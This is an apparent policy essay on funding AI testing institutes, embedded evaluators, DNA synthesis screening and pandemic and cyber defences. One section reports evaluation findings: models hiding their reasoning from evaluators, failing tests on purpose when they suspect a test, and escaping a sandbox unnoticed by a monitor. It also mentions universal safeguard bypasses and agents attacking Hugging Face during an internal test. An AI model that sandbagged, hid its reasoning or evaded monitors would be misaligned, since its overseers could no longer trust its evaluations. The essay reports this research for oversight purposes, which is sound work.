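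AISI has a milder version of the same problem. It depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all back its Alignment Project. That money goes to outside researchers, and AISI has published many unwelcome findings about its partners' models, so there is little sign that it softens its conclusions. Still, a developer that disliked a report could stop giving AISI early access to its models, and only a law could prevent that.

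### The price of a proper American institute

In spring 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a sharp rise in hacking ability, the White House hurriedly formed a task force and financial regulators called in bank heads. Weeks later, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still didn't have access to Mythos. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, uses this scramble to argue for a bigger testing centre. It estimates that a limited one would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million.

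A limited centre would run basic tests for the most serious risks, such as AI help with weapons or cyberattacks, and write baseline standards. It would have little time to work with industry or foreign partners. An equipped centre could carry out all its tasks under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, including regular tests of foreign models and analysis with the intelligence agencies.

| Work of an equipped centre | Cost ($ million a year) |
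|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
| Following AI progress and running evaluations | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | 10.2 |
| Management, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | about 32 |
| Total | 84 |

IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000, which is a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. At that rate, the first four lines would pay for about 150 people. IFP then adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, 10 percent for other overheads, 10 percent for contracts and 8 percent for computing. Computing comes to less than $6 million, which is plausible if a run costs a few hundred dollars.

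The pay assumption is less reliable. IFP admits that its flat rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers, who would need special pay. Government institutes already struggle to keep senior researchers. IFP also assumes that a finished test can run for many years without a major update, freeing engineers for other work, but Zero Energy lasted for one round of testing. If models' other dangerous abilities improve as quickly as hacking, a centre will have to keep rebuilding its tests, and $84 million may be too little.

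IFP points out that $84 million is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. It also calculates that America would spend $850 million a year if it gave the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That figure depends heavily on what counts as the budget. Britain's £66 million is a share of roughly £1.3 trillion in total public spending. The same share of the American federal government's roughly $7 trillion would be about $350 million, which is still far more than IFP asks for.

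A better argument for the money is that a testing centre would only need to reduce the risk slightly to justify it, though nobody can show that one does. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate Olson's rule, a catastrophe would cost a large state $25 trillion. That state should be willing to pay $84 million a year for a centre that lowers the annual chance of catastrophe by one in 300,000.

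For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked Congress for $27 million, close to the price of IFP's limited centre. It drew up the request before Mythos and GPT-5.5 appeared. The fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, and on 8 November the Associated Press was still giving the allocation as $10 million a year, which suggests that the increase had not arrived. (IFP counts about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund.)

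The administration doesn't have to wait for Congress, because NIST has about $1.1 billion a year for its laboratories and its leaders can move much of that between projects. A bill called the EPIC Act would also create a foundation through which charities and companies could support NIST's work. Coefficient Giving could pay the whole $84 million out of its 2026 commitments. But a donor can't give a centre access to classified intelligence, and donations from AI companies would raise the usual concern about a conflict of interest, since the companies would be funding the body that tests their models.

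### Assessors inside the companies

Developers have begun to offer a private alternative. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from the non-profit METR now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

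OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask a group to delay publication.

Embedded assessors have an employee's access, so they can examine how a company trains its models, what it lets them do and whether it follows its own rules, which a government tester normally can't. AISI usually tests a finished or nearly finished model for a short time, whereas the developer's staff may have used it internally for months. Some of the danger arises in that period, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

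The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's position, however. Banks must admit examiners by law, while METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them, and a company could end such an arrangement when it mattered most. It is reasonable to let companies redact trade secrets, but redactions are hard for outsiders to police because readers can't judge the importance of what was removed. Non-profits also lack a government's secret intelligence about attackers. They are a good addition to public institutes and much cheaper for taxpayers, but they work only at developers that invite them.

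### Models that are harder to watch

Evaluators rely heavily on the reasoning that models write down while they work. For example, if a model fails a hacking test after writing that the network looks fake and that failing would be safer, the evaluator knows not to trust the result. But if the model can reach the same conclusion without writing it down, the failure looks genuine to the evaluator.

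Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still make mistakes when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

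In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. A second AI system monitored their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed complicated steps. AISI tested a pre-release version without safeguards and told it to escape, so these rates don't measure how often a model would do this unprompted.

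AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight matters more because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. As systems become harder to monitor, the same test gives a funder less assurance each year. An institute can respond by testing for longer, checking models' internal activity as well as their words, and building better monitors. These measures cost more than funding of £60 million a year was meant to cover.

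### Who acts on a result

Neither AISI nor its American counterpart can block a release, and critics can fairly call this a weakness. If AISI had concluded in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was too dangerous to sell, it could have told OpenAI, ministers and the public, but OpenAI could still have launched it.

Developers do act on some findings, most clearly when AISI shows them how to get round their safeguards. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), reports that AISI's testers took about 40 times longer to find a universal way past a model's safeguards with a newer generation of models than with the previous one. Developers had their own reasons to improve, so the gain isn't all due to AISI. It also may not last, because in February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that finds universal bypasses even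 for the best-defended systems. But fixing a safeguard requires little sacrifice from a developer, and AISI gets cooperation on such repairs without needing a veto, whereas persuading a company to cancel a model would be much harder.

Defenders can act even if the developer does nothing. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy result, NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the risks they face had changed. According to KBY Technologies' summary, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), NCSC advised them to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

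How much notice a public test gives depends on how soon anyone can run a similar model without safeguards. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the pattern holds, open-weight models will match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027, though AISI warns that they may take longer to reproduce the latest jumps. Even so, a hospital that needs a year to replace its old computers has reason to start now, and it might not have known that without a public test.

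Other institutes and researchers can use AISI's tools. This is the best argument for a government to pay for testing even if its country has no frontier developer. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, its free software for building and running evaluations. It has since added dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for isolating agents safely and a library for experiments on controlling untrusted models. AISI also belongs to an international network that compares methods, where it works with institutes in Australia, Germany and elsewhere. A small country can therefore contribute a specialist team without copying the whole institute.

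Finally, lawmakers can base rules on tests. A law could forbid the sale of any model that can take over a hardened network unless its safeguards meet a certain standard. Enforcing it would require a test for the ability, another for the safeguards, and officials competent to run both. At present OpenAI defines "Critical" and decides which of its models qualify. AISI agreed with the rating, but OpenAI was free to ignore its opinion. Under such a law, testing would become a form of restraint, because the same test could determine whether the model goes on sale.

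## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A testing institute may find that a model would help someone make a pathogen, but that person would still need materials. One of the most important is synthetic DNA, which laboratories order online from companies that make it to the customer's sequence. If these companies screen both orders and customers, they can stop some attacks, whichever AI model the attacker used. DNA sellers and their customers bear the cost.

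### Why a pathogen maker may need a supplier

A virus is genetic code wrapped in protein. The virus that causes Covid-19 has about 30,000 bases, the chemical units of the code, compared with 3 billion in the human genome. The sequences of many viruses are public, so someone without a sample of a virus may be able to rebuild it from synthetic DNA. Microbiologists did this with poliovirus in 2002 for $300,000. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) estimates that the same materials now cost under $1,000.

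Building a virus takes laboratory skill as well as materials, and AI may be starting to supply some of that skill. In a trial that IFP describes, 153 novices spent eight weeks on the kind of laboratory tasks needed to build a virus. Overall, AI models from mid-2025 didn't help substantially, although the novices who had AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Today's models are much more capable, so the overall result is only weakly reassuring.

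The IFP strategy comes from staff of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity projects and helped pay for the trial. With research partners, they compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and thought none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen uses synthetic DNA. Sellers can also infer something about a buyer's purpose from an order for DNA, but not from an order for pipettes. Gene-length DNA is hard to make well, so only about 200 companies sell it. Sentinel Bio has long promoted screening and has an interest in this conclusion, but all three reasons are easy to check.

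### An order from start to finish

To screen a university laboratory's order for a gene, the seller first checks that the customer is real and has a plausible use for the gene, by looking at the customer's employer, publications and any sanctions. The industry calls this "know your customer", a term borrowed from banking.

Software then compares the ordered sequence with a database of known ones. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes the usual rule, which is to flag the order if the closest match is a "sequence of concern", one associated with a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

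A flag proves very little, because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order pieces of dangerous viruses. An employee who knows some biology therefore reviews the match and, if necessary, asks the customer what the DNA is for. The company then ships or refuses the order, and may report a suspicious buyer to the police. If it keeps a record, investigators can later trace misused DNA.

Many large sellers have screened orders voluntarily since the late 2000s, but others screen badly or not at all. Sentinel Bio's staff once ordered a short fragment of the Ebola genome to their shared office and were asked no questions. A 2025 study suggested that many companies shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed its methods, but the IFP strategy says several unpublished studies, including one its authors helped run, support the general conclusion. There are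 good reasons not to publish which sellers are careless, but this means outsiders have to take these studies on trust.

### What a check costs

Screening sequences costs a seller almost nothing. SecureDNA, a screening system described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, is free and automatic, and keeps customers' orders private. Checking customers costs more. One study that IFP cites put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and found the AI-assisted checks at least as accurate.

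A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. The human check would add 7 to 20 percent to the cost of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check less than 2 percent. These percentages fall if the customer orders again. Sellers also have to follow up flagged orders, and customers have to wait while they do.

The seller pays for screening and, as with other public goods, gets little in return. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), a summary of work by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, points out that companies that skip the checks can charge less and deliver faster than responsible competitors.

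National screening costs more than the price of a single check might suggest. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. These figures imply a cost of about £60 million a year, as much as the AI Security Institute's planned budget. The estimated return depends on how many pandemics screening would prevent, which nobody can measure.

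### When AI redesigns the sequence

Software that looks for similarity can miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble anything in its database. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues, including several makers of screening software, published a test of this problem in *Science*. They used AI design tools to rewrite proteins of concern so that their sequences changed a lot but their predicted shapes stayed similar. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, so some of the rewritten proteins might still have worked.

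Four screening tools could not reliably detect the rewritten sequences. Their makers then updated the software, and detection of the versions judged most likely to work rose to about 97 percent on average. The team worked only on computers and didn't make any of the proteins, so the study couldn't show how many were dangerous. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins as stand-ins and suggested that the AI tools were not yet good enough to produce versions that both worked and escaped the updated software.

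In a follow-up, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, asked whether the updated software could also recognise short pieces of the redesigned sequences. They cut 5,505 of these sequences into roughly 700,000 pieces between 25 and 200 bases long, and did the same with 1,036 harmless ones. They then scored each tool with a measure that penalises both missed threats and false alarms:

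MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the tool labels correctly. FP is the number of harmless sequences it flags as dangerous, and FN is the number of dangerous sequences it misses. A perfect tool scores 1 and a tool that guesses scores about 0. With 100 sequences of each kind, a tool that labels 90 of each correctly scores 0.8, and one that labels 75 of each correctly scores 0.5.

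Two of the four tools worked well without changes on pieces of DNA as short as 50 bases. A third missed too many threats and the fourth raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. Scores at 50 bases still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a seller's choice of software matters a lot.

The follow-up was easier than real screening in some ways. It used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already flagged as whole sequences, and it submitted all the pieces of each sequence in a single order. It also didn't test proteins that AI had designed from scratch. Wittmann and colleagues expect present methods to fail if AI becomes able to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

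The proposed remedy is software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking how closely it resembles known sequences. *Beyond sequence similarity* suggests starting with toxins, which are simpler than a pathogen's other functions. No version is ready for everyday use, and a very short piece may not contain enough information for any software to predict what it does. Sellers would then have to rely more on who the customer is and what else that customer has ordered.

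### How much one careless seller matters

How closely DNA screening fits the weakest-link description depends on what happens after a seller refuses an order. Suppose a buyer with bad intentions picks sellers at random. Each has a chance q of catching the order, and a buyer who is caught has a chance d of giving up or being arrested. Otherwise the buyer tries again. The chance that this buyer eventually gets the DNA is:

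P = (1 − q) / (1 − q(1 − d))

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that sellers who screen catch 90 percent of dangerous orders.

| Share of sellers that screen | Buyer succeeds if refusals have no consequences | Buyer succeeds if half of refusals end the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% |
| All | 100% | 18% |

If refused buyers face no consequences, a persistent one will eventually succeed, so reporting suspicious orders to the police is as important as refusing them. Screening also depends on buyers being unable to tell which sellers screen. A buyer who can identify a seller that doesn't will succeed at the first attempt, however careful the others are.

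Sentinel Bio's staff and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande built a fuller model that also counts people deterred before they order anything. In it, screening achieves little until more than half of sellers do it, then improves quickly. They compare screening to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. The comparison is a little generous to screening, because a car thief has to avoid the device in every theft, while someone planning an attack may need to obtain the DNA only once.

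### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which covers DNA and RNA. The policy was 15 months late and replaces a 2024 framework that let sellers vouch for their own screening.

The policy applies to anyone who receives federal money for life science research, directly or through another grantee. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms. Grantees must buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

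- put every order of 50 bases or more through screening software that NIST has verified
- check its customers
- report flagged orders to the authorities
- keep records for at least eight years

The same purchasing rule covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised. A grantee who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against their whole university.

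The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, with the last starting in October 2027. The 2024 framework would have set the screening threshold at 200 bases and lowered it to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The stricter threshold therefore arrives a year later than planned, but with outside verification.

Most of the technical work falls to NIST, the standards agency that also houses America's AI testing institute. It must write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, verify the software and test whether suppliers can catch dangerous orders. The rest of the scheme can't operate without verified software, but the policy makes all these duties "subject to the availability of funding". 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, says NIST has a great deal to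 do in a short time and may not get the money. NIST could pay for the work out of its laboratory budget, but only by cutting something else.

The policy's largest gap is privately funded research, which makes up an estimated quarter of human pathogen research in the United States. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will find it simplest to screen every customer, but nothing requires them to, and companies that sell only to private customers have little reason to start screening. The policy also exempts machines already in laboratories, though it encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins.

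Whether to publish the names of approved suppliers is a harder question. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says the health department will keep a public list, which grantees need to follow the rules. Sentinel Bio's staff had warned in June against public lists of companies that screen, because they also show attackers which companies to avoid. Companies missing from the list may still screen, so attackers can't be sure which ones don't. But the conflict will remain while screening is compulsory for some sellers and optional for others.

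### Laws that would cover every seller

A bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would largely end that division. U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would cover everyone who sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to customers in the United States, regardless of who funds the customer. The Commerce Department would have to write the rules within a year and review them at least every two years. Auditors would place test orders at random, and sellers would submit information about suspicious sequences to a shared system that could detect a dangerous order split between companies.

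The table compares the bill with other rules. Its details for Europe and New Zealand come from *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

| Measure | Who must comply | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy | Federal grantees and their suppliers | Loss of funding, penalties for defrauding the government | Taking effect until October 2027 |
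| Cotton-Klobuchar bill | All who sell to US customers | Audits, test orders, damages of up to $750,000 | In committee |
| EU Biotech Act | All who make or sell in the EU | National audits, fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposed, adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK guidance | Nobody, it is voluntary | None | Published in October 2024 |
| New Zealand bill | Private sellers | For a regulator to decide | Stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |

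The maximum damages are $750,000 in the United States and 5 percent of revenue in Europe, so a company with sales above $15 million would risk more in Europe. Britain's government has called mandatory screening a priority but still relies on guidance.

A companion bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 10197, has been in committee since 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants their sponsors to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress. Even if that happens, the rules probably won't apply before 2028.

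Mandatory screening has unusually wide support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of an open letter calling for it. Signing was easy for them, since DNA sellers would bear the cost. Several American DNA manufacturers also signed, but many of the large ones already screen and would gain from a law that made their competitors do the same. This raises the fear that the law would protect big companies from small ones. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) replies that the market is fragmented, cheap screening tools are available and regulators can adapt the rules to different kinds of business.

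#### Reaching sellers abroad

About 25 percent of the companies that sell gene-length DNA are in the United States, 33 percent in China and 11 percent in the EU. American and European laws would directly cover only a little over a third of them. Purchasing rules affect more companies, because a foreign company has to meet American standards to keep American customers. Sentinel Bio's staff spoke to a German supplier that had bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

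American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think that a requirement covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. This seems optimistic for the sellers that matter most, since a company with no American customers can ignore American rules, and a company with some American customers could screen only those customers' orders.

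China has no national screening rules, although large Chinese companies such as BGI belong to an international consortium whose members agree to screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. In many poorer countries, the government hasn't considered screening and nobody has opposed it. A funder could make progress there by providing free software and helping to draft rules.

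### What money can buy

Charities have already paid for some of the basic tools. Besides SecureDNA, sellers can use the Common Mechanism, free software that *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* presents as a global minimum standard. Philanthropic money also helped start a consortium that has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. Sellers need a shared classification because companies that use different lists will disagree about which orders to flag. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, by Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, compares screening tools using a set of test sequences that NIST built.

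Independent test orders would be a good next purchase. A seller that misses one dangerous order in ten still has a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of catching 20 test orders in a row, so a fair audit needs at least that many. At typical prices, the DNA for 20 orders costs between $1,400 and $4,200. The DNA to test all 200 or so sellers of gene-length DNA would cost less than $1 million, though the auditors, lawyers and secure premises would cost more. A foundation could start this without waiting for Congress, but it couldn't punish a company that failed.

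Another project would let researchers prove their identity once and use the same credential with every seller, which would make customer checks even cheaper.

The shortage of people is probably more serious than the shortage of money. Sentinel Bio's staff count fewer than 50 people in the world who work full-time on DNA screening, and none who work full-time on securing benchtop machines. They want five times as many. Employing 250 people would cost less than $90 million a year, at the $350,000 per employee that IFP assumed for an American AI testing centre. The field is so small that the same experts tend to build the tools, test them and advise governments. Alexanian, for example, helped build the Common Mechanism, co-wrote both of Wittmann's studies and now runs Sentinel Bio's DNA programme.

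Funding can make screening so cheap that sellers have no good excuse to skip it, but some will still see no benefit in doing it. After two decades of voluntary efforts, too many sellers still don't screen their orders. Covering every seller requires a law, which is much easier to pass when free screening tools already exist.

### Targets for 2030

Sentinel Bio and IFP propose four goals for 2030. More than 80 percent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Attackers should be unable to tell which companies might let an order through. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily.

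The 80 percent figure is a target, not a threshold at which screening starts to work, and it would be hard to reach. Even if every seller of gene-length DNA in the United States, China and the EU screened, coverage would be only 69 percent, so the plan needs several smaller countries as well as China. Covering sellers of shorter DNA would be harder, because there may be five times as many of them.

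In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) welcomed the November policy as a big step towards these goals but admitted that screening might become less reliable than Sentinel Bio had hoped. In the previous six months, new ways to assemble short pieces of DNA had made it unsafe to screen only whole genes, and more capable AI agents had exposed weaknesses in many current procedures. Sentinel Bio is paying for improvements to screening, its main project, but says it would give screening a lower priority if the technology advanced faster than the improvements.

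Other critics think screening gets too much attention even when it works. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University supports it but points out that scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering it new. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks. Sentinel Bio's staff partly agree. They think intervening in the supply of live pathogens is comparably important, and the organisation has started a separate programme to do so. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* adds that harmful DNA need not come from a known pathogen, so a list of known threats can miss it.

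Screening is still a reasonable purchase despite these objections, because it costs little and forces an attacker to use a harder or riskier route. The objections are reasons to pay for other defences as well. SecureDNA's developers expect that screening may keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, though AI protein design will gradually erode that protection. Screening can give governments some of the years they need to develop and distribute vaccines and other defences that work however an attacker obtained the pathogen.

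## Pandemic and cyber defences

DNA screening tries to stop an attack before it starts. Vaccines, clean air and patched software protect the people and machines an attacker would target, whichever company's AI the attacker used. This matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a developer can close a criminal's account or strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs itself.

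Attackers already use such models. In November 2026 Britain's NCSC said that recent AI-assisted attacks were cheap and fast largely because attackers could easily combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

These defences also help against natural pandemics and ordinary crime, so even a finance minister who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely has reason to buy them. Donors are spending more on biosecurity. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation plans to favour defences that work against any pathogen because, as Zaremba explains, AI could help attackers create many different pathogens.

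### What a cut in transmission achieves

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If a measure covers a fraction f of all transmission and prevents a fraction e of what it covers, then:

new R = old R × (1 − f × e)

Suppose a new virus has an R of 2, and 60 percent of transmission happens in schools, offices and other shared buildings. Air cleaning that prevents half of the transmission there cuts the total by 30 percent and lowers R to 1.4. If respirators prevent 30 percent of the remaining transmission, R falls to 0.98. The table shows the outbreak from 100 infected people through ten rounds of infection, or about 50 days if each round takes five days.

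| Measures | R | New infections in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 102,400 |
| Air cleaning | 1.4 | about 2,900 |
| Air cleaning and respirators | 0.98 | about 80 |

Two mediocre measures can therefore stop an outbreak that either alone would only slow. But stopping a virus with an R of 5 takes an 80 percent cut in transmission (1 − 1/R), and the two measures together would only lower its R to about 2.5. The calculation assumes that the measures act independently. They would achieve less together if the people who wore respirators mostly worked in clean air already.

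### Early detection

An ordinary laboratory test checks for one known pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software then searches for dangerous sequences or for unfamiliar ones that become more common each week. Sewage samples cover a whole city without anyone having to see a doctor, but they contain very little of any one virus. Swabs from patients or air travellers contain much more but cover far fewer people.

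In 2022 British scientists testing London's sewage for poliovirus found it, and the health service offered boosters to the city's young children before doctors had found any cases of paralysis. An American programme that sequences swabs from arriving air travellers reported the BA.3 version of Omicron 43 days before anyone else in the country. Both programmes found something that hospitals had missed, but neither case proves that sequencing would catch an engineered virus in time.

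Sequencing a million fragments costs roughly a dollar on the largest machines. Suppose a virus accounts for one fragment in 10 million once one percent of a city has caught it. A billion fragments would then contain about 100 from the virus and cost about $1,000 to read. Doing this every day at 20 sites would cost $7.3 million a year, and staff and laboratories could make the total several times higher. The one-in-10-million figure is an assumption, and the real share differs enormously between viruses.

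Spending more has sharply diminishing returns. Ten times as much sequencing could find the virus when only 0.1 percent of the city had caught it, but if infections double every three days, that is just ten days earlier. The earlier warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, but many governments did little until March.

### Respirators and clean air

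An N95 respirator must filter out at least 95 percent of test particles, but unfiltered air can leak in around the edges. Reusable respirators with a rubber face seal leak less and last for years. At about $30 each, buying one for each of 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, or $150 million a year over ten years, not including storage and spare filters. Workers wearing them could keep power, water and food supplies running even during a very deadly outbreak.

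The laboratory evidence is strong, but trials in daily life have shown weaker results. Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks in a trial covering 600 Bangladeshi villages, and the share of people wearing them properly rose from 13 to 42 percent. Symptomatic Covid-19 infections, confirmed by blood tests, fell by about 9 percent. Most of the masks were surgical, and most people still didn't wear one. Trials among hospital staff haven't shown a clear advantage for N95s over surgical masks, perhaps because staff also catch infections at home or during breaks. People would probably wear respirators more carefully if they thought the disease was likely to kill them, though nobody has been able to test this.

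Air cleaning doesn't depend on anyone remembering to wear anything. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of virus settles at:

C = E / (k × V)

The concentration of virus in a room's air settles at about E/(kV), where E is the amount of virus that infected people breathe out each hour, V is the room's volume, and k is the number of times an hour that ventilation, filters or light clean a roomful of air. If ventilation provides two air changes an hour and a portable filter adds the equivalent of four, the concentration falls to a third. Someone sitting face to face with an infected person gets much less protection.

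Putting a $300 filter in each of 30 rooms in America's roughly 100,000 public schools would cost $900 million, plus replacement filters and electricity.

Far-ultraviolet light could clean air faster. At a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, it damages viruses and bacteria, but the outer layers of human skin and eyes absorb most of it, so the lamps can shine into occupied rooms, unlike ordinary germicidal lamps. Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that the lamps reduced airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98 percent, equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour. The lamps typically cost hundreds of dollars or more each and produce some ozone, an irritant gas, so rooms still need ventilation.

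Evidence that ultraviolet light prevents disease comes mostly from older lamps. During a measles epidemic in 1941, the engineer William Wells and colleagues found that about 13 percent of susceptible children caught measles in Philadelphia-area classrooms with lamps, compared with 54 percent in classrooms without them. Later school trials elsewhere mostly failed to repeat this, and the usual explanation is that the children infected one another on buses. If so, the lamps had a high e but a low f in the formula for R. In Lima, Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs that were not exposed elsewhere, and ultraviolet lamps cut the share infected from 35 to 9.5 percent.

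Air cleaning clearly removes pathogens, but how much it would slow an epidemic is unknown. A good purchase for a state or foundation would be a large trial that cleaned the air in most of the places where a group of people met, including transport.

### Vaccines in a hundred days

Moderna gave its Covid-19 vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020, about 65 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. Designing the vaccines was quick, and trials and manufacturing took most of the time.

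The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund, wants to cut the whole process to 100 days. It aims to do as much as possible in advance by developing a trial vaccine for each dangerous family of viruses, agreeing on how to test new versions, and keeping factories ready. CEPI set out to raise $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026, or $700 million a year.

Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year of use. They later estimated that a vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8 million more. Both figures come from models, but even a tenth of that benefit would justify CEPI's budget. An engineered virus might not belong to any family CEPI has prepared for, or its designer might have altered the parts that vaccines target.

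If each round of infection takes five days, an outbreak goes through 20 rounds in a hundred days. It would grow about a millionfold at an R of 2, but only about 840-fold at an R of 1.4. By lowering R, respirators and clean air could keep an outbreak small enough for a vaccine to arrive in time.

### Finding and fixing flaws in shared software

Most programs rely on libraries, code that other people have written and often give away. A flaw in a popular library affects thousands of products, and one repair can protect all of them once their makers install it. The people who maintain these libraries are often volunteers.

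Fuzzing is a standard way to find software flaws, in which a tool runs a program on millions of odd inputs and checks for crashes. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to add AI to this process. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and they fixed 43 of these. They also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average. DARPA spent nearly $30 million on prizes, and the teams published their systems.

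At first hardly anyone outside the competition could use the systems, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that existed only for the competition. A later project, OSS-CRS, lets people run them on their own machines, and its developers used the winning system to find ten new flaws in eight projects. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has now taken on OSS-CRS. A public programme can easily spend tens of millions on an invention without budgeting the small sum needed to make it usable.

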